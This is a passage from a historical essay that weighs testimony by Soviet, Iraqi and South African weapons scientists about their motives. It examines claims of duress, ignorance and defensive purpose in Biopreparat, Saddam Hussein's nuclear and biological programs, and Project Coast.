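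Scientists at the second level could believe the false claim that their work was defensive. Those at the third level could not use this justification, because their superiors had told them outright that the work was offensive. Popov reported a legal argument for continuing, in which military officers thought that entirely new agents would get around the treaty because they would be dangerous but "not illegal". The journal that interviewed him added a note correctly rejecting this argument, since the treaty's restrictions depend on an agent's purpose, not on whether it is new.

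The parity argument remained, and someone like Alibek may have sincerely believed it, but it would still have justified very little. If the Americans had been cheating, the Soviet Union could have complained to the Security Council or openly withdrawn from the treaty. Weapons that Moscow denied having also could not do much to deter anyone. Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, valued them for their surprise and low cost, according to Smithson, and surprise is an advantage for whoever strikes first.

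Alibek's own belief lasted until late 1991, when he toured the abandoned American sites with a Soviet delegation. In FRONTLINE's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he says that a general on the military side threatened to fire his subordinates if they found no evidence of an offensive program. Alibek reported that there was none, and resigned within weeks. He had another reason to go, according to The Independent, which quotes him as saying that he wanted to become a citizen of newly independent Kazakhstan and work there, until he found that its leaders were interested in biological weapons too.

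### How far to trust the witnesses

Alibek had a book to sell and later ran a business. PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* introduces him as president of Hadron Advanced Biosystems, which had US government contracts for biodefense. In the FRONTLINE interview, he urged the government to fund research into strengthening the immune system, the approach he was already working on. Popov also worked for Hadron. Because the two best-known witnesses in America were colleagues and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between strangers.

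Alibek's figures also vary. In *Biohazard*, he puts the Soviet stockpile at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of other agents. He told FRONTLINE that the total was "dozens or even hundreds of tons", and that nobody had calculated it in that way. Domaradskij told Orent that the whole program was an adventure and that "nothing much ever came of it". Each man's account suited him, since a huge program made Alibek's knowledge more valuable and a failed one made Domaradskij's part in it smaller. Popov's account falls between theirs. He said that the military had adopted a few of the new strains but very little from his own project.

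Reporters have not always taken these interests into account. The editors of MIT Technology Review commissioned a rebuttal to run with *The Knowledge* (2006), a profile of Popov. But *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (2026) still repeats Alibek's phrase about stockpiles "for use against the United States and its Western allies".

Sources other than Alibek support much of the basic story. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, had already described the program, and The Independent reports that the two accounts matched. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal Kremlin papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the program. These records can confirm that the program existed and that its leaders lied about it, but they do not explain why the scientists took part. The only evidence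 for that is the scientists' own accounts, which are most believable where they are unflattering, as when Alibek describes feeling flattered and indifferent or Domaradskij says he slept well.

Zilinskas writes that the officers and officials who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have called it purely defensive, despite Yeltsin's admission. In The Moscow Times' *Vector Laboratory Probes the Secrets of Smallpox*, Sergei Netesov, Vector's deputy director, says that his institute looks after dangerous viruses to find ways to fight them, and that this is "morally right". He was describing research done a quarter of a century after the last case of smallpox, and his description may be accurate for that period. It is also very close to what Popov's superiors used to tell scientists at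 the second level.

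## What Iraqi weapons scientists said in exile, to inspectors and in custody

Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's nuclear weapons program, was detained before he took the job, whereas the Soviet biologists who said they were afraid mostly described vague threats. He was a particle physicist with a British doctorate who had worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to a profile in Science. Saddam Hussein's government put him under house arrest for supporting his colleague Hussain al-Shahristani, who had refused to work on a bomb. The Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri said in a 2009 interview published by MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, that Jafar's detention lasted 18 months. The physicist Richard Wilson, quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, said that Saddam personally released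 Jafar in early July 1981 and asked him to head a secret bomb program.

Saddam had just released Jafar from detention, so he hardly needed to make an explicit threat. Jafar therefore has a better claim to duress than any other leading scientist in the Iraqi programs, at least for agreeing to start. But duress excuses only what a person does to avoid the threat, so it excuses less if the person volunteered ideas, worked with enthusiasm or threatened others in turn.

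### The Israeli strike and the war with Iran

In his memoir, Jafar stressed a different cause. Lewis (2005), in *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir*, reports that the book, published in Norwegian as *Oppdraget* ("The Assignment"), traces Iraq's quest for the bomb to the Israeli raid that destroyed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Khadduri said much the same in a BBC interview for the raid's 25th anniversary, which the Israeli news site Ynet reported. Before the raid, he said, the scientists were "only dabbling with some calculations". Afterward they guessed that an order to make a bomb would come. "We were psychologically ready for it," he said, and they took up the work "whole-heartedly". His account, at least, does not suggest duress.

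The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer checked the claim about the raid against new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. But Saddam had wanted a bomb for years. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Saddam said publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactor was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon, and in December 1979 he directly ordered his scientists to build one. If Khadduri's figure of 18 months is right, Jafar's detention began within weeks of that order.

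These findings are compatible if Saddam gave the order in 1979 but had no organized program until 1981. The raid would then explain why large-scale work began when it did. It would not show that the scientists' earlier work was innocent, and any who knew about the 1979 order could not honestly say that Israel had started it all. The explanation also conveniently shifted responsibility to a foreign power, as Heisenberg's did when he wrote in 1947 that German uranium research had been a response to the Allies.

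Iraqis had good reason to be angry about an attack on a reactor that international inspectors were monitoring. But the reactor was legal because Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the scientists' response to the raid broke that promise.

The war with Iran, which began in 1980, is better documented as Saddam's motive than as the scientists'. The Iraq Survey Group searched for banned weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003. According to *Nuclear*, a chapter of its 2004 report, usually called the Duelfer Report, Iraq set up an office for uranium enrichment in January 1982 but took serious steps toward a nuclear infrastructure only near the end of the war with Iran. Jafar's organization took its final form in January 1989, after the fighting had stopped. The wartime emergency was over by then, but the work could still be justified as deterrence because Iran remained a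 possible enemy.

### Hamza, Khadduri and their readers

Khidir Hamza, who escaped from Iraq in 1994 and became the best-known Iraqi exile in Washington, admitted to a less patriotic motive. He said he joined the nuclear effort in 1972 for the professional challenge and did not take the prospect of a bomb seriously. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2000 memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*, he expected the weapon to serve only as "diplomatic leverage". He later received a high salary, foreign travel, expensive cars and a house in Saddam's presidential compound. "I had sold out for a Mercedes," he writes, in a passage quoted in Middle East Quarterly (2002).

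Hamza's confession is believable as an account of what kept him in the program, because people rarely invent this kind of confession. But in it he also presents himself as highly valued by Saddam, which others disputed. In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission for disarming Iraq. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, he called Hamza "a professional liar" who was useless and always looking for promotions. Kamal was not a reliable judge of honesty. In the same conversation he denied that Iraq had begun a crash program to build a bomb after invading Kuwait in August 1990, though the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed that it had. He also said that he had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing.

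David Albright, an American nonproliferation analyst, had less reason to be hostile to Hamza, with whom he had published an article in 1998. The following year he and a colleague commissioned a report from Hamza on how Iraq gathered nuclear information. In *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, Albright and O'Neill (1999) found the draft deficient and Hamza's interviews inconsistent, and say that he did not respond to their comments.

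Hamza also changed his account of Osirak. In the 1998 article, he and Albright wrote that the Iraqis had believed they could evade inspections there. In a 2000 interview he implied that inspectors had been a real obstacle, and in 2003 he said that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor". Reiter, who collected these statements, does not explain the changes. On February 1, 2003, weeks before the invasion, Hamza published a column titled "The Inspectors Have Failed Us", according to Project Syndicate's *Khidhir Hamza*. His admission that cheating at the reactor was difficult is more believable than his earlier claim because it weakened the column's argument.

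In 2001, a Middle East Quarterly interviewer told him that his memoir sent a mixed message, because it warned that Iraqi nuclear weapons were imminent but compared the Iraqis to the bumbling Inspector Clouseau. American officials worried about Iraq would have found the warning more useful than the comic portrayal.

Khadduri had the opposite purpose, and self-published *Iraq's Nuclear Mirage* in Canada in 2003 to refute what he called a "massive deception" in Washington that had led to the war. According to Peake (2004), in *The Bomb in My Garden*, a review in the CIA's journal, Khadduri listed many of Hamza's embellishments. He also made the program look small. But according to the Associated Press (2003), he wrote in the book that Iraq would have needed at least several more years to build a bomb, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would probably have had one by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not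 invaded Kuwait. The two estimates are close, despite the title of Khadduri's book.

Khadduri spoke with pride about the work in his BBC interview, saying that Iraq had hidden the scale of its program "exceedingly well" from foreign intelligence until after the 1991 war. By contrast, his former colleague al-Tamimi says in MEMRI's *Former Iraqi Nuclear Agency Official Dr. Alaa Al-Tamimi* (2024) that the military program brought Iraq only disasters.

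### Obeidi's garden

Mahdi Obeidi's memoir has held up better under checking than Hamza's. Obeidi studied in Colorado and Wales, returned to Iraq in 1975 and applied to its atomic energy commission, where his superiors told him the program was peaceful. In 1987 Kamal put him in charge of a secret project to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Obeidi obtained restricted designs and equipment from firms in several Western countries. After the Gulf War in 1991, Kamal ordered him to keep the plans and key parts, which Obeidi had already hidden in the garden of his Baghdad home. Peake writes that Obeidi "never thought to refuse" the order.

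The phrase suggests habitual obedience, which is not quite duress, though under Saddam the habit probably came from fear. The order itself is plausible. The Iraq Survey Group found that in 1991 Kamal wanted a senior scientist to keep at least one full set of the nuclear documents, and Kamal told UNSCOM that people in the military industries had been asked to take papers home. But the group also reported two cases of enrichment scientists who kept documents and technology, "apparently acting on their own", because they expected the work to resume. Obeidi was very probably one of them. If so, American investigators thought he had acted on his own initiative, while he said he had followed an order.

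Both may be partly true, since Obeidi had hidden the material before the order came. He then kept quiet for twelve years, during which Kamal defected, returned to Iraq and was killed. When inspectors came back in 2002, Obeidi decided to leave the papers buried, and he revealed them only after American troops had occupied Baghdad. Peake says that Saddam's security services might have killed Obeidi and his family if they had found the cache. That danger is odd if he was simply obeying an order, but it makes more sense after 1995, when Kamal, who had given the order, defected.

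The Americans briefly arrested Obeidi and then brought him and his family to the United States. He had good reason to tell them that he had acted under orders. Still, the names and dates in his book can be checked, and David Kay, who had led the search for Iraqi weapons, found the story largely accurate.

### Misleading Saddam

In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. In April 1987 Jafar told senior colleagues on the atomic energy commission that they would miss the deadline. One immediately asked whether Saddam would hear of this, and nobody told him. Participants remembered the discussion, which lasted hours, as the most stressful meeting of the program, according to Page 99 Test (2016), a blog that quotes Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics*.

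They could hide the problem because Saddam had weakened the state institutions that might have checked on them. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that Saddam's scientists gave him only selected information, and that when they could no longer deny the delays they blamed Kamal's agency. Saddam responded by putting Kamal in charge of the program. Kamal, who was notoriously brutal to his employees, threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays. He never did, but the scientists could not have known that he wouldn't, and they had seen what had happened to Jafar.

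Braut-Hegghammer's account attributes the bomb's delays to weak institutions, infighting and long meetings in which scientists blamed one another. It contains little sign that any of them delayed the bomb on purpose, which would have been a much better moral defense. Hiding failure also probably helped the program to survive. According to Khadduri, a 1990 report from Jafar to Saddam contained "blatant exaggeration", and its wording could have persuaded a reader that Iraq had made a couple of kilograms of enriched uranium when it had made a couple of grams. The Iraqi scientists seem to have misled Saddam mainly because they were not succeeding, whereas Lev Landau tried to do as little weapons work as he could and stopped when it was safe.

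Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is a useful check on the memoirs, but it is not entirely independent of them. According to Lawfare's *Debunking Nuclear Proliferation Myths with Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, she used the archives of the International Atomic Energy Agency and others, along with long interviews with senior scientists and officials. The archives can show what the scientists reported at the time, but her explanation of why they hid bad news depends partly on the same kind of recollection as the memoirs.

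### Hindawi's proposal and Taha's team

Nassir al-Hindawi, a professor at Mustansiriyah University in Baghdad, seems to have acted before he was ordered to, so fear of disobeying would not explain why he started. In the early 1980s he proposed that Iraq develop biological weapons, and Saddam's office forwarded his proposal to the main chemical weapons plant. Smithson credits the proposal with energizing the program by the mid-1980s. Kamal told UNSCOM that a doctor from the university had at first been Rihab Taha's boss, and agreed when an inspector suggested this was Hindawi. Kamal said Hindawi had stayed until the research on the program's main agent was finished.

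Smithson explains that Iraqi scientists pitched projects to win research money and advance in the Ba'ath Party, and that some of the officials they pitched to may not have understood the science. She describes one researcher who proposed a poison that can take decades to cause disease. Iraq accepted the proposal, which bewildered UN inspectors. It made so little military sense that it is easier to understand as a bid for money or standing.

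Hindawi's best defense is that even ambition can keep a scientist safe in a dictatorship, since a leader is less likely to arrest someone he values. Landau's usefulness protected him in the same way, but the state had already demanded his work, whereas Hindawi offered something new. Even if Hindawi needed to please the regime, he could have proposed something else, so duress does not excuse the proposal. Nor could he easily say that someone else would have done it, because although officials were also interested in such weapons, he was the one who gave them a plan.

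Taha led the biological research team under a director who reportedly told her that he wanted "applied research to put in a bomb". Unlike Soviet recruits at the lower levels of access, she therefore could not have thought that the work was purely defensive. She rose high enough to brief Saddam on important matters.

In the late summer of 1991 Taha required the scientists at two sites to sign a paper saying that they would be executed if they revealed the program's progress. This threat against talking came after Iraq had stopped making the weapons, so it can excuse the signers for lying to inspectors but not for the work they had already done. It is less of an excuse for Taha, who delivered it, although she was probably passing on orders and may have been frightened herself. Hamza had similar power over colleagues, and told Albright and O'Neill that he had jailed one for speaking Arabic in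 front of German suppliers, who might have worked out what Iraq was doing.

Scientists who had no such power still had reasons besides fear to stay. From the early 1990s a law on "scientific patronage" gave selected scientists cash twice a year, and in the late 1990s the government raised salaries in the nuclear and military agencies. It also barred former nuclear weapons scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. For them, duress is a strong defense for staying, whatever they felt about the work.

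### Stories told in custody

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group questioned many of these people, compared their answers with captured documents and interviewed Saddam himself. The Group acknowledged the weaknesses of this evidence in its *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI* (2005). The Americans had announced that they might prosecute people who had worked on the weapons, and those who feared this may have held back information. Interrogators changed so often that some detainees sat through dozens of sessions, many with newcomers who repeated old questions. The detainees learned what their questioners wanted and developed a "party line" in which they blamed everything on Kamal or on Saddam's son Qusay.

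Senior detainees also lived together at Camp Cropper, a prison in Baghdad, where one of them regularly questioned the others after their interrogations. The Iraq Survey Group suspected that this had allowed some of them to coordinate their accounts or intimidate others. They had months to agree on a common version, which the German physicists at Farm Hall had done within two days. Blaming Kamal was convenient because he was dead, but it was also partly accurate, since he had run the programs and ordered much of the concealment. The main fault of this account was that it left out what people like Hindawi had done without being told.

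The group thought technical staff were mostly cooperative, especially with former UN inspectors whom they knew and respected. One admission probably came from this kind of questioning. In 1991 Taha's staff had dumped a deactivated biological agent near one of Saddam's palaces, in an area surrounded by his elite guard's barracks. They concealed the location from the UN for years. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, they said they did so chiefly because they were afraid to tell the regime where they had put it.

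No one is known to have threatened the scientists over the dumping, and fear was a safe excuse to give after Saddam's fall. But anyone who had worked under Saddam would have expected severe punishment, and the scientists had nothing else to gain by hiding the site. The UN could not accept Iraq's account of what it had destroyed, and the missing material helped convince other governments that Iraq still had weapons. Fox News (2015) quotes Rod Barton, who took part in the group's interrogations: "We knew there was a lie, but we jumped to the wrong conclusions."

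## Testimony under oath about South Africa's Project Coast

Unlike the Iraqi detainees, the scientists of Project Coast testified in public and under oath, first to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 and then at the criminal trial of the program's head, Wouter Basson. They still had reasons to slant their testimony, because some wanted amnesty and others had a grudge.

### How the evidence came out

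On January 29, 1997, narcotics detectives in Pretoria arrested Basson after watching him hand a bag of Ecstasy tablets to a business associate. He ran, fell into a stream, and later said he had mistaken the police for Israeli agents who wanted to kill him. Detectives soon found trunks full of Project Coast documents at the home of another associate.

Later that year Jan Lourens, an engineer who had designed assassination devices for the program, applied to the Commission for amnesty. The Commission could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes to people who fully disclosed them. Chandré Gould, one of its investigators, later wrote a doctoral thesis on the program, *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (2005), in which she describes Lourens's motives as "self-serving and cynical" as well as a search for absolution. He knew that the secret would not last and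 that exposure could end his career or lead to charges. Many policemen who applied for amnesty chose from a small group of sympathetic lawyers. Lourens instead hired a respected anti-apartheid lawyer, which helped to win the investigators over, and he told them who his colleagues were and what each had done.

Government officials wanted the Commission to hold its hearing in private, partly because they feared a public one would spread knowledge of the weapons. The Commission insisted on a public hearing, which opened on June 8, 1998, but agreed to withhold technical documents. Seven of the eleven witnesses came willingly. Basson went to court to avoid testifying and lost. He began on July 31, less than twelve hours before the Commission's authority to hear him ran out, and his lawyer left halfway through the day to catch a plane.

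Basson's trial opened in October 1999 with 64 charges, including murder, fraud and drug dealing. The prosecution called 153 witnesses, and the defense called only Basson. Judge Willie Hartzenberg dropped six charges early, ruling that an amnesty for troops in Namibia covered Basson and that South African courts could not try crimes committed abroad. Prosecutors asked the judge to step down for bias, and he refused. On April 11, 2002, he acquitted Basson of all remaining charges, and five generals in the courtroom applauded. The prosecutors appealed as far as the Constitutional Court with limited success, and never tried Basson again. In *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*, James (2026) blames legal mistakes, political caution and problems with the evidence.

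Although Hartzenberg acquitted Basson, he accepted that soldiers in covert units had murdered captured fighters from SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, and some of the army's own men whom they saw as security risks. He did not accept that Basson had supplied the drugs they used. Gould writes that the prosecutors' hardest task was to connect Basson personally with weapons that scientists said they had made and soldiers said they had received.

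Between 1997 and 2003 Gould also conducted more than 50 interviews with scientists and others connected with the program. She sent the interviewees her notes to check, and compared their accounts with each other and with the documents. She found that their wish to be seen in a particular way had affected their memories. Basson and some of the scientists refused to talk to her, so her conclusions about motives rest mainly on the accounts of people willing to discuss them.

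### Front companies and their recruits

Project Coast's chemical front company was Delta G Scientific, and its biological one was Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, outside Pretoria. A third, Infladel, handled money and information. According to Lourens, its name was short for *in flagrante delicto*, "caught in the act".

The companies made it easier to buy equipment despite sanctions, and they took on real commercial work to look like viable businesses. A recruit could therefore accept what looked like an ordinary job, with good laboratories and time for their own research. Many recruits already knew one another from the University of Pretoria. The scientific staff was small. Delta G had 165 employees in 1987, of whom Gould estimates about 20 were scientists, and Roodeplaat had about 31 technical professionals at its height.

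Gould found that nobody coerced these recruits. They joined for the pay and working conditions, out of curiosity, or because their previous work bored and frustrated them. Nearly all sympathized with the government. Gould and Folb write that most openly or tacitly supported its racist ideology and believed the country was at war. Few protested or left, and some had joined knowing exactly what the program was for. Looking back, they saw themselves as idealists.

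This finding is believable partly because most of the scientists did not claim that anyone had forced them to join, even though a plea of duress would have helped them with the Commission, prosecutors and their neighbors. The main exceptions are a few conscripts with scientific qualifications, who had to do military service somewhere.

Johan Koekemoer, who headed research at Delta G, told the Commission that his work was essential to the country's defense and "no different from the work conducted at Porton Down and Edgewood Arsenal", the British and American military laboratories. The comparison is somewhat convincing for research on protecting soldiers, but much less so for the 912 kilograms of Ecstasy he made in 1992 and 1993, which the military said it wanted for crowd control. Koekemoer doubted the drug would work for this and said that Basson and Delta G's managing director, Philip Mijburgh,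 had put him under tremendous pressure.

The threat that recruiters described had some basis. South African troops in Angola had captured Cuban vehicles with air filters and antidotes to nerve gas, which their commanders took as a sign that the Cubans might use chemical weapons. Willie Basson, a chemistry professor unrelated to Wouter, set up Delta G after Wouter told him about chemical stockpiles in neighboring countries. But the captured equipment mostly justified defensive measures, such as buying antidotes. Gould and Folb (2002) conclude in *Project Coast* that the main reason for the program was to deal with political opposition at home.

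Gould sees a similar pattern in South Africa's nuclear weapons program, which the political scientist Peter Liberman has studied. Scientists in both programs were unclear about the political strategy behind the weapons, but the science interested them. The nuclear scientists could justify their work more easily. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991, so they broke no treaty by building the bomb, and they could call it a deterrent. The defense minister, Magnus Malan, said that the country would have used nuclear weapons only to retaliate for a nuclear or chemical attack. Gould points out that if this was true, South Africa did not also need chemical weapons as a deterrent.

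### Weighing poisons against vaccines

Much of Roodeplaat's military work was a search for poisons that could kill one person and leave no trace in an autopsy. Its scientists also worked on vaccines for animals. Gould writes that their consciences stayed clear, and describes a "moral economy" in which they decided that the good of protecting animals from disease made up for the harm of supplying weapons against enemies of the state.

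Several of the senior staff were veterinarians and may well have cared about the vaccines, but such work seems to have been a small part of the program. Schalk van Rensburg, who ran laboratory services at Roodeplaat, told the Commission that commercial projects grew from 5 percent of the work in the early years to about 30 percent, but never took more than 10 percent of the budget. Adriaan "Daan" Goosen, Roodeplaat's first managing director, testified that 177 of the 203 project files in Basson's trunks dealt with biological weapons and 26 were commercial. Only 34 of the 177 concerned antidotes or treatment. The files may not be a representative sample, since Goosen noticed that many final reports were missing, but a lot of vaccine files would have to be missing to change the overall proportions much.

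Even a better balance between vaccines and poisons would not have done much to justify the work. Making vaccines did not require making poisons, and the scientists could have worked on vaccines at the university many of them came from. Healthier sheep did not benefit the people the poisons were meant for. The vaccines also helped conceal the poisons, because commercial work made Roodeplaat look like a normal business.

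Adriaan Botha, a junior microbiologist, modified a bacterium while trying to develop a vaccine for sheep. He knew that the result could also be used as a weapon, but felt sure that he could stop his managers from demanding it in quantity, which they never did. The microbiologists had been getting projects of this kind approved by adding the phrase "has military application" to their proposals. Botha's group was therefore using the military's money for its own interests while assuming that the military would not ask for weapons in return.

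In 2002, years after the program had closed, Goosen tried to sell some of its leftover material to the American government. As proof that he had it, an intermediary flew to the United States with a sample of the modified bacterium hidden in a toothpaste tube. Gould presumes that Botha had given Goosen the material. American officials tested the sample and confirmed that it was what Goosen had said, but they decided against the deal and told the South African police. Botha's confidence had depended on his own managers' lack of interest, but by then other people were doing the buying and selling.

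Van Rensburg, who oversaw work on a contraceptive vaccine, justified it partly by how slow the research was. He told the Commission that fertility studies made up 18 percent of all projects. Basson had told him the vaccine was for women soldiers in UNITA, South Africa's ally in Angola, but Goosen said the intention was to give it to black South African women without their knowledge. Van Rensburg was skeptical of Basson's explanation, but he thought that useful results were at least ten years away and that the project might earn the company some money. Roodeplaat never produced the vaccine.

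### The gun dealer's excuse

According to an affidavit by André Immelman, who directed Roodeplaat's military research, Basson frequently reassured the scientists that the person who uses a firearm irresponsibly has to answer for it, not the arms dealer.

The comparison to a gun dealer fits someone who sells a gun with lawful uses to a customer whose plans he does not know. But it is hard to think of a responsible use for an untraceable poison. A dealer who knows that his customer is planning a murder is an accomplice, so the excuse works only if the scientists did not know what their customers planned to do. Goosen testified that he and his colleagues agreed very early never to ask for details. When someone requested a substance, they wanted to know only the circumstances that might affect the dose.

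Goosen knew that there were targets, and he asked Basson to reassure him that they were "legitimate". He counted anyone who threatened the security of the apartheid state as legitimate, and recalled conversations in which people mentioned leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, as suitable targets. By his own account, he had given Basson a venomous snake even before he set up Roodeplaat, after hearing that it would help disguise a killing as an accident.

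In court, the people involved shifted responsibility for the poisons, and their accounts together left nobody to blame. The scientists pointed to Basson and to whoever used the poisons. Soldiers said Basson had supplied the poisons. Basson testified that he had introduced three security policemen to Immelman because he was too busy to deal with them himself, and that he never learned what Immelman gave them. Niel Knobel, the surgeon general, had said that only Basson knew the details.

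### How Immelman stopped asking

Immelman said that he began to question the legitimacy of the work some time after the mid-1980s. He took his doubts to Basson, who told him that the State Security Council, a powerful cabinet committee chaired by the president, had approved every project. Immelman had no idea who or what the council was, but he took Basson's word for it.

Around this time Roodeplaat had a new managing director, Wynand Swanepoel, a dentist from Basson's old army unit. Swanepoel often reminded Immelman how important it was to stay on good terms with Basson, which Gould reads as an implicit threat. Immelman gradually realized that people were probably using the toxins he supplied to commit murder. He testified that he became resigned to this.

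Immelman also kept a 1989 list, headed *Verkope* (Afrikaans for "Sales"), of poisons and disease agents he gave to people Basson had introduced to him. If he dated his doubts correctly, he made these deliveries after the doubts began. They seem to have changed how he felt about the work but not what he did. The only person he is known to have asked was the one with the most interest in reassuring him, and the answer was about who had authorized the projects, although Immelman had worried about whether they were right.

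Immelman had reason to stress Basson's influence, since he was describing his own part in supplying murder weapons. But a witness trying only to protect himself would more likely have said that he never guessed their purpose than made the unflattering admission that he was resigned to it.

### What the plea of ignorance is worth

Some people at the companies do seem not to have known about the military's role. Lucia Steenkamp, a junior scientist at Delta G, reported to Basson every four months on her doctoral research, which was related to AIDS. She thought he was a client from Armscor, the state arms company, and did not know that Delta G belonged to the military. Gould attributes this to naïveté and adds that junior scientists who enjoyed good facilities did not ask awkward questions.

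Corrie Botha, Delta G's production manager, had a weaker claim to ignorance. Staff stripped the labels from raw materials on arrival and gave the materials code names. His superiors told him which process to follow and where to leave the product but never what it was, though he could often work it out.

The companies took secrecy seriously in other ways. Scientists had to lock their offices even to walk down the hall, and could not discuss their work outside their own teams. One man at Delta G complained to his wife about tensions at work and had to answer to his boss for it the next day, so some of his colleagues suspected that their homes were bugged. Scientists elsewhere in Pretoria jokingly called Delta G "the secretive organisation". Yet Delta G scientists also told Gould that most of the staff usually knew what others were researching, through gossip and conversations in the tearoom.

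The secrecy should have made staff suspicious even when it hid the details, because a company that makes household chemicals does not usually swear its chemists to silence. Senior people at Roodeplaat knew much more. A lawyer at the trial asked Klaus Psotta, an organic chemist, whether he had ever envisaged someone using one of his preparations against enemies of the state. Psotta replied that in the political climate of the time it would have been almost impossible to imagine any other purpose, and that in principle he had no qualms about it. Mike Odendaal, who headed microbiology, said he had supplied bacteria after hearing that they would be used to poison ANC members at a meeting. He later heard that people there had become ill, though the court had no proof of this.

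Van Rensburg chaired Roodeplaat's Animal Ethics Committee and had to review his colleagues' proposals for animal experiments, but they would not let him into the laboratory where they did the experiments. Access would probably have improved the treatment of the animals, but it would not have helped the people the poisons were meant for, because an animal ethics committee has no reason to consider them.

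Van Rensburg defended his participation by citing fear, testifying that Basson had told him that leaving the company or speaking out against it could have life-threatening consequences. He would have had little success claiming ignorance of the program's purpose. When he went through a list of 163 projects for the Commission, he calculated that 66 percent involved potentially lethal toxins, and that only 6 percent of those dealt with treatments or antidotes.

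Van Rensburg had some reason to believe such a threat, because the covert units had murdered soldiers who talked too freely. Two other managers had been pushed out. Willie Basson, who had grown uneasy about the program's direction, left Delta G in 1985 after what looks like a trumped-up accusation of fraud. Goosen lost his position in 1986 after superiors accused him of talking recklessly at a scientific conference, and then ran a dog-breeding business on the same site. Neither man seems to have come to physical harm, but van Rensburg could not count on being treated the same way. His fear is a fair excuse for staying, as it was for many Iraqis, but it does not explain why he joined.

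### What privatization paid

Between 1989 and 1991 the military privatized its front companies on terms that favored the managers. Swanepoel admitted to the Commission that he had invested 50,000 rand in Roodeplaat shares around 1989 and received 4 million rand when the company was privatized. Mijburgh made about 15 million rand from Delta G. The program's budget for the six years to March 1993 was 270 million rand, roughly $95 million at the 1992 exchange rate. According to the auditor's figures, about 70 million rand of that went to privatization.

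The prospect of these profits probably did not attract anyone to the program. When Roodeplaat started, Goosen, van Rensburg and the other directors received shares, but they had to sign blank forms for transferring the shares to someone else, and all understood that the state owned the company. High salaries helped recruit scientists, but the large payouts came at the end and gave managers a reason to stay until then and keep quiet afterward.

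Immelman was among those who did well from privatization, while Goosen and van Rensburg got nothing. Gould believes that this was the main source of their grievances, and both became cooperative witnesses who helped bring the story out. Documents support much of what they said, so their grudge is no reason to dismiss it, but it is a reason for caution when they describe other people's greed or present themselves favorably in a conversation with Basson.

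### Amnesty, indemnity and blame

The law offered amnesty only for crimes with a political objective, and excluded those committed for personal gain. Applicants therefore had reason to confess in detail, to describe what they had done as service to the state, and to mention money only when discussing other people. Few military men applied. Basson never did, and one of the generals who came to applaud his acquittal had led a campaign to discourage officers from applying.

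Witnesses at the trial had a different incentive. Under South African law, a court can protect witnesses from prosecution for crimes they admit to while testifying against someone else, if they testify honestly. This encourages witnesses to confess, but also to blame the accused. Hartzenberg concluded that the soldiers had blamed Basson for this reason.

One incident shows how far such testimony can be trusted. Johan Theron, a soldier, and Kobus Bothma, a military doctor, described taking three young black prisoners to a remote army camp, where Bothma tried out a substance on one of them and the men were then killed. Bothma said he walked away while Theron gave the fatal injections, but Theron said they had taken turns. Bothma named Basson as the source of the substance and the orders, which Basson denied. Because the two accounts conflicted, the judge would not find that Basson was involved.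 Gould replies that neither man had any reason to invent his own part in a murder. That seems right, but both are more believable about what they admitted doing than about what the other man did or who had sent them.

Basson's testimony could not earn him amnesty, and he admitted nothing. He spent nine weeks on the stand, and his lawyers did not present any documents to support his account. He said many of the prosecution's documents were fakes made to support the program's cover stories. He described a chemical attack on a town that prosecutors could not find on any map, and when they challenged him, he became vague about the date. Project Coast really had forged papers to hide itself, so prosecutors had difficulty proving that any one document was genuine.

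Testifying could also protect a career. The University of Pretoria questioned whether a scientist in its veterinary faculty was fit to keep his post, and he and others kept their jobs by proving they had cooperated with the Commission. Colleagues shunned some of the witnesses anyway, but several witnesses said they felt tremendous relief at having spoken after years of hiding the work even from their families.

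### The case before the medical council

Basson is also a cardiologist. The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which regulates doctors, has pursued him for longer than the prosecutors did. It received complaints around 2000 and opened an inquiry in 2007. On December 18, 2013, its panel found him guilty of unprofessional conduct, but according to the North Gauteng High Court, it acquitted him on two charges and part of a third. The news site Medical Brief reported that one finding concerned suicide capsules he had made for soldiers to use if captured.

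The panel still had to decide on a penalty. Basson asked its members to step down because medical associations they belonged to had petitioned for his removal from the register of doctors. They refused in March 2015, but the High Court in Pretoria ruled in his favor in 2019. When the council sought to appeal, the North Gauteng High Court explained that the members could belong to an association but should have disclosed that they did not share the petition's view. The Constitutional Court then dismissed the council's attempt to appeal, Medical Brief reported.

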